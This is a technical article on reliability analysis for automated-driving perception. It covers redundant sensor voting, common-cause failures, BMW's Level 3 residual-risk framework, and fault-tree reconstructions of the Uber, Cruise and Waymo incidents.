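Decomposition also fails when the channels do different parts of the job. Suppose a car must brake for pedestrians but not for roadside posts, and it uses the camera to tell them apart and the radar to measure their distance. Losing either channel then violates the requirement. The fault tree has an OR gate where decomposition would require an AND gate, so neither channel can have a lower ASIL because the other backs it up.

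A team can still use ASIL decomposition for malfunctions if it handles them separately from performance. It might require each channel to deliver its specified measurements or report a fault, and assign an ASIL to that requirement. The team also needs to limit how often both channels miss the same object while working as specified, for example to one pedestrian in a million. That limit would be part of a common risk budget like the one in BMW's unified safety concept. To verify it, engineers have to record what each channel detected in the same encounters.

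## Do redundant sensors multiply small failure probabilities?

Manufacturers would like to test each sensor channel separately and multiply the miss rates, because this needs far less data than testing the channels together. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Showing a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss for each channel, compared with about three million encounters without a joint miss to show the combined rate directly.

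With three channels, the car also needs a rule for disagreements. Under two-out-of-three voting, it brakes if at least two channels report the pedestrian, so it fails to brake if at least two miss them. The minimal cut sets are the three possible pairs. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

An encounter in which all three channels miss is a miss for all three pairs, so the first three terms count it three times. The last term subtracts the two extra counts.

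Voting also limits false alarms. Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and reports a phantom on one empty stretch of road in 1,000, again independently:

| The car brakes if | Misses a pedestrian | Brakes for a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| any channel asks | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| at least two ask | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| all three ask | 3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

Of the three rules, only two-out-of-three voting improves on a single channel in both respects, and BMW used a version of it. Werling and colleagues apply the formula to the three Bayesian estimates from their hypothetical test of 1,000 encounters (0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%) and get 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many. They assume independence here because the sensors work on different physical principles.

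### Mobileye's case for separate channels

The best-known version of this argument comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua aim for at most one accident caused by a sensing mistake in 10⁹ hours. Checking this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They propose three separately engineered subsystems with two-out-of-three voting, and they don't require full independence. For any two subsystems, they assume only that

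P(both fail) ≤ c · P(first fails) · P(second fails)

for some constant c. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and reports a false one with probability at most p, the vote goes wrong with probability at most 6cp². They conclude that about 10⁵ examples are enough, instead of 10⁹.

The arithmetic is right if c is small. With c = 1, p may be at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and showing this takes about 230,000 examples without an error. With c = 100, the number of examples needed rises only to 2.3 million, because it grows with the square root of c. But if the subsystems always failed together, c would be 1/p, which is nearly 80,000 for p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The argument therefore depends on evidence about c, and the paper gives only qualitative reasons to think c is small.

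Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras cope with metal objects but work poorly in bad weather. Fog impairs both cameras and lidars, but the paper expects the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, which are different errors. This distinction doesn't always hold, since fog can also make a lidar miss a car, as in the PEGASUS scenario. The paper adds that a subsystem impaired by fog will make the car drive slowly. This helps if the subsystem recognises the fog, but not if it overlooks a pedestrian in apparently good conditions.

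Mobileye has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses the sensor data first. Mobileye also describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it.

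These figures seem to come from multiplying 10⁴ hours by 10⁴ hours, which gives 10⁸ hours squared, not 10⁸ hours. The rate at which independent failures overlap also depends on how long they last. If each channel fails for two seconds once every 10,000 hours, the failures overlap about once every 90 billion hours; if each failure lasts an hour, about once every 50 million hours. Using probabilities per encounter avoids the problem.

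Mobileye's safety architecture of November 2024 relies less on averages. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, requires failures to be no more frequent than those of human drivers, but calls this insufficient and also requires the system to eliminate unreasonable risk. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation*, an account of a talk Shashua gave in 2025, describes a design in which any failure involves at least two subsystems. In a fault tree, this means every minimal cut set has at least two members, which an analyst can check without assuming independence. The design extends voting to questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane runs. A primary system gives an answer, a guardian checks it, and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. The wrong answer gets through only if two of the three fail.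 *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, gives the resulting error as order ε² if each system fails with probability ε, again provided the failures are independent.

### What one shared condition does

Suppose each of three channels misses 0.1% of pedestrians normally and 5% in some condition, such as heavy spray, that is present in 1% of encounters. Each channel's average miss rate is

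0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00149.

Putting this average into the voting formula gives about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. But all three channels meet the spray at the same time, so the analyst has to apply the formula in each condition first and average afterwards:

- without spray: 0.99 × 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.0 × 10⁻⁶
- with spray: 0.01 × 7.25 × 10⁻³ = 7.25 × 10⁻⁵

The total is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the first result. Spray accounts for only a third of each channel's misses but 96% of the system's failures, and testing the channels separately would give no reason to suspect this.

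The error arises because the same conditions weaken more than one channel. If spray affected only the camera, multiplying the averages would give the right answer, about 4 × 10⁻⁶. If it affected the camera and the lidar but not the radar, the true figure would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, still more than five times the product of the averages. The radar can't prevent these failures because the camera and lidar outvote it.

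### Measured correlations

Reliable figures for how often real cameras, radars and lidars miss the same object are hard to find. Berk and colleagues (2018) listed the dependence of perception errors between sensor technologies among the problems not yet fully solved. They had developed a way to estimate sensors' error rates by comparing redundant sensors, without a record of what was really there. A pedestrian whom every sensor misses is the hardest case for any such method, because the sensors don't disagree.

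Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the dependence between neural networks on toy problems. They used the correlation ρ between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two networks with the same small error probability p,

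P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

The networks behave as if they were independent only when the correlation ρ is about as small as p. In the spray example, ρ is only 0.016 for each pair of channels.

When two networks learned handwritten letters from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images reduced this to about 0.58. For small colour photographs, the figures were about 0.74 and 0.66. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. With separate training images, each network misread about 10% of the letters. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same letter 1% of the time, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6%.

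The group also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were, to see whether errors became independent among images of similar difficulty. The correlation fell to about 0.25 in the most uncertain group, which was still too high for independence. Training the networks to make different errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing them different views of a three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors, worked better, but not well enough to reduce testing as much as hoped. The networks were small and often wrong, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't transfer directly to cameras, radars and lidars. The results do show, however, that developing networks separately doesn't alone guarantee that their errors are independent.

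Even a weak correlation between subsystems greatly increases the number of test images needed. In the group's most favourable calculation, showing that a single system is safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two subsystems would need 52 million if they were independent, but 37 billion with a correlation of 0.01. Showing that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy reduces the number needed only if the evidence for independence comes from another source.

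### Where the dependence comes from

The scene is the most obvious source, as with the pedestrians partly hidden by parked vans. Engineers can choose sensors with different weaknesses, but they still have to check each task in each condition. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) does this check for a Level 4 sensor layout. The layout met every requirement for the car as a whole, but fell short in six cases when the analysis considered each direction separately. The largest gap was in measuring the relative speed of objects ahead in urban fog after the radars had failed. A fault tree that combines camera, lidar and radar failures under an AND gate would hide this gap.

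Training data can cause the networks for different sensors to miss the same objects. If the people who label the recordings overlook wheelchair users, or the recordings contain none, the camera and lidar networks may both fail to detect them. BMW trained its channels on separate datasets for this reason. Separate recordings help less if the people labeling both sets follow the same incomplete instructions.

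Fusion software can also undermine redundancy. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that sensors with overlapping views are not independent if the car needs all of them to build its picture of the road. Mud on one lens can spoil the whole picture. In the fault tree, a fusion software error belongs under an OR gate above the sensor channels, where it is a single point of failure.

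Training one network on all the sensors can also lose the benefit of redundancy. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz construct an example with two sensors that are easy to learn from and one that is hard. Networks trained separately and combined by majority vote reach an error of order ε². A single network quickly learns to use the two easy sensors, but its error then stays at ε for a long time during training because the third sensor matters only in the rare cases where the first two disagree. The example is artificial and comes from a company that sells the alternative, so it shows only that this can happen.

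Sensors also share brackets, wiring and washer fluid. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) catalogued camera and lidar faults and injected them into Baidu's Apollo driving software. Their list includes misaligned cameras and shifted lidar mountings, both caused by bumpy roads. A single pothole could cause both faults, and an empty washer tank can leave every lens dirty. These shared causes are the easiest to draw in a fault tree, where each appears as the same basic event under every channel it affects.

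### Dependence in the tree

Reliability engineers often represent shared causes in redundant hardware with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables all the channels at once. For two-out-of-three voting, the probability of failure is then about

βp + 3((1 − β)p)².

In the tree, the shared failure is an extra basic event with probability βp beside the voting gate, and an OR gate combines the two. Even when β is small, the shared term dominates. With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the shared term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the independent term is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

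The model suits a failed power supply, which disables every channel. Spray only makes each channel more likely to miss, so no single β describes it. The table shows the β that would reproduce the correct result in the spray example for three designs:

| The system fails if | Product of averages | Correct result | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| both of two channels miss | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% |
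| at least two of three miss | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7% |
| all three miss | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08% |

An analyst who estimated β for one design and reused it for another could be wrong by a factor of more than 50. Multiplying the averages is least accurate for the design that looks safest, where the result is almost 400 times too low.

Splitting the tree by condition keeps the cause visible:

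```
At least two of three channels miss the pedestrian
└─ OR
   ├─ INHIBIT, while there is no spray (0.99)
   │  └─ 2-OF-3 vote, each channel misses 0.001
   └─ INHIBIT, while there is spray (0.01)
      └─ 2-OF-3 vote, each channel misses 0.05
```

The split tree still assumes independence within each branch. If half of the spray is light, with a 1% miss rate, and half is heavy, with a 9% miss rate, the average is still 5%, but the system's failure probability rises from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. When a condition affects all channels alike, every finer split raises the result, and the tree provides no criterion for when to stop splitting.

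The natural way to check independence is to count joint misses, but they are rare. In 10,000 ordinary encounters, each channel in the spray example would miss about 15 pedestrians, and the vote would fail 0.75 times on average. Almost half of such tests would have no vote failures at all. In 100,000 encounters, the engineers would expect seven or eight failures instead of the 0.7 that independence predicts, which is enough to reject independence. Confirming the rate predicted by independence would take about 450,000 encounters without a failure.

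Testing in the suspected condition takes far fewer encounters. In 1,000 encounters with spray, each channel would miss about 50 pedestrians, and at least two channels would miss the same pedestrian in about seven encounters if their misses were independent within the spray. A count of 20 such encounters would mean the branch needs another split or the channels share a weakness nobody has identified.

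## How did BMW get from a risk budget to a residual-risk estimate?

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drove the 7 Series through motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver answered emails or watched a film. Werling and colleagues published the safety framework behind it in March 2025 and followed one hazard from the initial risk budget to a change in how the car drives. They chose example numbers that were clearer but less realistic, so the figures below illustrate the method and do not describe the car BMW sold.

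The framework's risk acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance: switching the system on must, on average, lower the risk of injury compared with a human driver. In the example, human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of comparable driving. The human reference rates are therefore 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for injuries that are severe or worse, and 10⁻⁸ per hour for deaths. The system must stay below both rates by an additional safety factor, whose value the example doesn't give.

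### From the budget to an allowed failure probability

The team gives each hazard scenario a share of the total risk budget, then accepts the risk, changes the product or sets a safety requirement. For example, it can accept the risk of a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, which it estimates happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour of driving. Even if the car never reacted and one crash in ten caused a severe injury, the risk would be only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The team changes the product by dropping automatic lane changes, because the failure rate they would require looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors.

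The hazard that needs a safety requirement is a partially blocked lane. A vehicle has stopped between two lanes, and the car ahead steers around it. If the automated car carries on in the middle of its lane, it hits the obstacle. The example assumes one such encounter every 50 hours, a collision whenever the car fails to react, and a death in one collision out of ten. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, the allowed failure probability is

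10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

Under ISO 26262, the same hazard gets E2, S3 and C3, and therefore only ASIL B. That rating doesn't show that the car must not fail in more than one out of two million encounters.

Demonstrating that figure directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of ordinary driving, according to the Bayesian estimate described earlier. The group therefore proposes two-out-of-three voting between radar, camera and lidar channels, each of which tracks objects and requests emergency braking if an object comes too close. A separate comfort channel does the normal driving, so the voter matters only when that channel reacts too weakly. The production car had a slightly more complicated version, which switched to a safe fallback path if at least two sensor channels detected a safety constraint violation.

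To test the channels, the team re-enacts the encounter 1,000 times on a track, drawing speeds and positions at random from a distribution fitted to customer fleet data. The channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times, which gives the earlier estimates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. The published example misprints these as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. If the channels miss independently, the correct values give the voter the same 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failure probability as in the last section, 22 times the budget. The misprinted values would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, well within the budget.

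More testing alone would probably not close this gap, because the raw miss rates in the example (0, 0.1% and 0.2%) already give a combined rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, four times the budget. Three channels would meet the budget if each completed about 2,450 encounters without a miss.

### Why the tree was only a first draft

The voter calculation is a small fault tree. Werling and colleagues recommend such trees early in a project, together with event trees, which trace the possible consequences of a failure to a collision and an injury. At that stage the probabilities come from earlier projects, and a rough answer is enough to estimate how much data the team will need. Fault trees also remain an option in the framework for random hardware faults.

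For the detectors, their main objection is that a basic event either happens or does not. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h, takes half a second to react (an invented figure) and then brakes at 7 m/s², as in the example. If d is the distance left when braking starts, v₀ the initial speed and a the deceleration, the impact speed is

v = √(v₀² − 2ad).

| Obstacle detected at | Impact speed |
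|---|---|
| 30 m | none, the car stops |
| 25 m | 24 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h |
| 15 m | 49 km/h |
| 8 m | 60 km/h |

The car needs about 28 metres to stop. A fault tree that counts every detection within that distance as a miss treats a crash at 24 km/h the same as one at 60 km/h, so it overstates the harm. Counting only the obstacles that the channel never detects would leave out all the crashes in the table.

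Common causes are the other difficulty. Stationary objects are sometimes hard to distinguish from the background with both radar and lidar. Rain shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance. Trucks can be hard to track because of their length, and hitting one may injure people differently from hitting a car, so the type of vehicle affects both the fault tree and the event tree. An analyst can split a tree by condition, as with spray, but speed, angle and rainfall vary continuously, and every split multiplies the branches. Ignoring common causes usually makes the risk estimate too low, while counting late detections as misses makes it too high. An analyst who does both can't easily tell which error is larger.

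### Finding out what shortens the detection distance

The framework replaces the event "channel misses the obstacle" with a continuous variable, the distance at which the channel has located the obstacle accurately enough. Werling and colleagues then look for what affects this distance using factor screening, a standard technique for finding the few influences that matter with a limited number of experiments. Under ISO 21448, this would be a search for triggering conditions, but they avoid that term because their factors need not be simply present or absent.

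In the example, sensor specialists suspect four factors and choose a low and a high level for each:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| x₁: sideways offset of the obstacle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| x₂: angle of the obstacle | 0° | 30° |
| x₃: speed of the automated car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
| x₄: rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h |

They first change one factor at a time and leave the others at their low levels. This takes 100 runs, 20 for each of five combinations. Offset and speed matter, but angle and rain apparently do not. They then test all 16 combinations six times each, which takes 96 runs. In this experiment angle matters too, particularly in combination with speed, and the confidence intervals are about a third narrower than in the first experiment.

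The data come from a formula that the group made up, so the reason for the difference is easy to see. With each factor coded as −1 at its low level and +1 at its high level, the measured value is

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise.

The two terms that contain the angle add up to −2x₂(1 + x₃), which is zero at low speed, where x₃ is −1. The first experiment tested the angle only at low speed, so it could not have detected the angle's effect. At high speed, turning the obstacle by 30 degrees lowers y by 8.

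The number of combinations doubles with each additional factor, so larger experiments test only some of them, on the assumption that most effects come from single factors and pairs. The group advises keeping even a weak factor if it affects several channels, since it could make them fail together.

Screening cannot find a factor that nobody put on the list. It mainly identifies factors that shift the typical detection distance. The experiment provides little evidence about the causes of complete misses, because a channel that misses one obstacle in 1,000 will most likely miss none in 96 runs.

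### A Bayesian network and 100,000 simulated encounters

The factors and detection distances become nodes in a Bayesian network. The team can fill in each part from a different source, such as fleet data for the traffic, track tests for the sensors and accident research for the injuries. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random encounters from the network. Each one runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose the type of obstacle, a car with a probability of 72% or a truck with 28%, and then its mass.
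2. Draw the automated car's speed and the obstacle's offset, angle and intrusion into the lane from a joint distribution for that type of vehicle.
3. Draw a detection distance for each channel, given the speed, offset and angle.
4. Work out at what distance each channel would request braking, take the middle of the three values, and calculate the impact speed.
5. Convert the impact speed and the two masses into the probability that somebody in either vehicle suffers a severe injury.

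Taking the middle value is the continuous form of two-out-of-three voting, because the second channel to react triggers the brakes. The masses matter because the lighter vehicle changes speed more. If a 2.5-tonne car hits a stationary car of the same weight at 40 km/h and the two move on together, each changes speed by 20 km/h. If it hits a stationary 20-tonne truck instead, the car changes speed by about 36 km/h.

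Across 100,000 simulated encounters, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter every 50 hours, this comes to 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour, with a sampling error of about 0.2 × 10⁻⁶. The human reference for all scenarios together is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the rate for this one scenario is more than seven times as high.

The result is not directly comparable with the scenario's original budget of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because that budget applies to deaths. If one in 15 of these injuries were fatal, as in the human statistics, the death rate would be about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 75 times the budget.

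The first tree appears to have left out most of the simulated risk. If complete misses are independent, two or more channels miss the same obstacle in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Even if every such encounter caused a severe injury, these encounters would account for only a fifth of the simulated risk. Most of the rest must come from obstacles that the car detects too late.

At a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, only about one of the simulation's 100,000 encounters would include two complete misses, and a third of simulations of this size would include none. The estimated sampling error is therefore unreliable for the worst crashes. This is easy to fix because the simplified model can run millions of encounters.

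Dependence between the sensors is harder to handle. In the example's regression for one sensor, the factors explain about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the detection distance, and the model treats the rest as independent noise. If a property outside those factors, such as dark paint on the obstacle, shortens the detection distance for both camera and lidar, the simulation will underestimate the risk, just as a fault tree would. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that these unexplained errors can be correlated and suggest modelling them jointly with a copula, but this requires measurements from several sensors in the same encounters.

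The simulation also covers only performance limits. In its framework, BMW leaves software faults to the development rules of ISO 26262 and analyses hardware faults separately.

### The redesign

The team next plots the simulated encounters to find which inputs contribute most to the risk. The main one appears to be the car's own speed, because at higher speeds the channels detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to stop. More accurate braking control would make little difference.

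In the fleet data, vehicles stop between lanes because traffic in the next lane is congested, so the team limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. The channels could also react faster if they filtered brief signals less, but the car would then brake more often for objects that aren't there. A lower top speed would also help, but it would make the system unavailable too much of the time.

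Suppose the next lane is at a standstill and the car's speed limit is 30 km/h, a value invented for this example. With the same half-second delay, the car needs about 9 metres to stop instead of 28. Detection at 15 metres, which led to a crash at 49 km/h in the table, now leaves enough room to stop, even with the same sensors. The group says the team sets the limit to keep the system within the overall budget, but gives neither the limit nor a new risk estimate.

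Plots like these can mislead if the inputs depend on each other, as weather and brightness did in the earlier camera example. Gansch and colleagues, who cite the BMW framework, also moved from trees to networks in 2025 and focused on this problem. Their causal network also lets the analyst calculate how much of a factor's effect travels along each path. In their invented two-sensor system, misses are 9.6 times as frequent in dense traffic as in light traffic. The direct effect of traffic on the second sensor would by itself make misses 8.1 times as frequent, while its effect on the first sensor, through hidden objects, would make them only 1.2 times as frequent. Improving the second sensor would therefore help more. Gansch and colleagues have not yet validated the approach on data from a real system.

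### What an outsider can check

Readers can repeat the published calculations and find the misprint by doing so. They can also criticise the order of the steps. But an outsider can't check whether BMW's real system met its criterion, because the paper does not disclose the full list of hazard scenarios, the measured miss rates, the dependence between the channels or the final risk estimate. Its four authors, one from BMW and the others from two companies and a university, say that the system performed as expected on the road, but they give no figures for this either. A dedicated team analyses every time a car brings itself to a safe stop, and BMW can switch the system off on a stretch of road where such stops cluster.

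Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the system in 2023, according to BMWBLOG. Werling and colleagues say their framework, which refers to UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, supported the approval. The original version of that regulation limits such systems to 60 km/h and to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It includes an audit, tests and an annex on functional and operational safety. The approval applies to a type of vehicle, so it does not establish the framework as a general standard or confirm any of the published numbers.

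BMW no longer sells the system. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, it went on sale only in Germany, for 6,000 euros, with the first cars due in March 2024. Two years later BMW confirmed it was dropping the option from the revised 7 Series because demand was too low to make a profit, BMWBLOG reported. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the system was still unavailable in November 2026, although development continued.

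BMW gave commercial reasons for abandoning Level 3 automated driving, but some of the measures that reduce risk also make such a system less useful. BMW's system did not work in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C. The electrive article *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) also attributes the decision to the technology's high cost and the few situations in which drivers could use it.

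The short sales period also makes it unlikely that road data will ever confirm the risk estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of severe injuries is below the example's human reference would take 20 million hours of automated driving without a severe injury. If each car drove itself in traffic jams for 50 hours a year, 200,000 cars would need two years to reach that total.

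## Would the trees have contained the crashes that happened?

BMW's published example uses invented numbers, but investigators have reconstructed a few real failures in enough detail to check what a fault tree would have needed to contain. The fullest account concerns a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo with a safety operator at the wheel, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the car recorded:

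| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
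| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar first detected her about 107 metres away, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h. With half a second's delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 38 metres to stop.

The car didn't brake because its software failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross its lane. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path only from the measured speed of an object it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

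By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than Uber allowed. In such cases the software suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It sounded no alert during that second and left the operator to react. After that, the design allowed full braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert, planned to slow down gently and hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

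### The Tempe crash as a tree

The right-hand column shows whether a basic event called "detector misses pedestrian" would have captured each cause.

```
Car hits the pedestrian almost without braking
└─ AND
   ├─ Automated system does not brake hard
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ System predicts the crossing too late
   │     │  └─ AND
   │     │     ├─ C  class is wrong and keeps changing      PARTLY
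   │     │     ├─ T  each change wipes the track history    NO
   │     │     └─ J  no provision for crossing away
   │     │           from a crosswalk                       NO
   │     └─ S  design withholds hard braking                NO
   ├─ V  Volvo's own emergency braking is off               NO
   └─ O  operator is not watching the road                  NO
```

Under the definition used so far, the system did not miss a detection, because it reported an object in time. An analyst could count a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle as missed, which would capture part of C. But a car should also brake for a bicycle crossing its path. The wrong label did so much harm because of T and J.

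Four of the six events (T, J, S and V) were design features present on every automated trip, so their probability was 1. In the car as Uber built it, the other two events, an unstable classification (C) and an inattentive operator (O), were enough to cause the crash.

The operator was a weak safeguard. On this trip she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The earlier Level 2 example assumed that drivers fail to step in one time in 100, which would have been far too optimistic here, even though a short glance does not always prevent a reaction. Uber's infrequent video checks had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

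Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

Event S mainly affected the severity of the crash. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when it detected the emergency, and braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h. In a tree whose top event is "car hits pedestrian", S would not be in the minimal cut set.

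### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes for Cruise, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from the published review. The evidence is weaker than for Tempe. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the review is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

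The Cruise car's detection worked at first. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Koopman's timeline shows that 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, the car's predictions were consistent with a collision between the pedestrian and the Nissan. But the software didn't account for collisions between other road users.

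The car lost track of the pedestrian two seconds before impact and recognised her only intermittently after that. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car sped up slightly and sent its first braking command half a second later. This late reaction fits the definition of a missed detection, so the pedestrian tree covers part of the first impact.

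The tree has no event that covers the dragging. The car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and, a twentieth of a second after stopping, set off again to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two other errors that Exponent found, one in locating the woman and one in locating the car. Cruise told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in its recall notice that its collision detection could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

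A tree for this crash would need a different top event, such as "car moves off with a person underneath". Its AND gate would combine the failure to detect her under the car, the misclassification of the collision, and the lack of a rule to wait for a remote operator. The manoeuvre that dragged her was a safety measure meant to get a car out of traffic after a crash. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects.

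### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall filings are much shorter. In the five used here, the cause field is either empty or marked as not reported, so the causes have to come from the defect descriptions and chronologies.

One of them reads almost like a minimal cut set. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true:

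- The map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole made the car keep away.

The car had perceived the pole but misjudged how much damage hitting it would do.

A wrong prediction caused a different problem in 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing lights and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August software release had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others, and the software could now wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the bus. An older rule against blocking priority vehicles then made the car move. The rule had not caused this problem before the update. Waymo received 12 citations, but there were no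 collisions. A fault tree drawn for the July software could have included both the prediction component and the rule and still been wrong for the software running in September.

The freeway recalls include some simple recognition failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which cars entered closed roadworks. In six, all in Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs. In the other seven, all in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day, cars drove between the cones. According to the filing, those cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

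Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The last three came after another update meant to reduce entries into closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). None of the 11 incidents caused a collision. Waymo has since taken its cars off freeways while it works on a lasting fix.

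NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a simpler case, in which two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The truck was being towed backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software may have predicted its motion wrongly. In another simpler case, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on.

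### What recurs

The table sorts the errors by type. The sorting involves some judgement, particularly for the Waymo recalls.

| Event | Miss | Wrong class or property | Wrong prediction | Wrong or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cruise, first impact | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Cruise, dragging | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Towed pickup | | | ✓ | |
| Utility pole | | ✓ | | |
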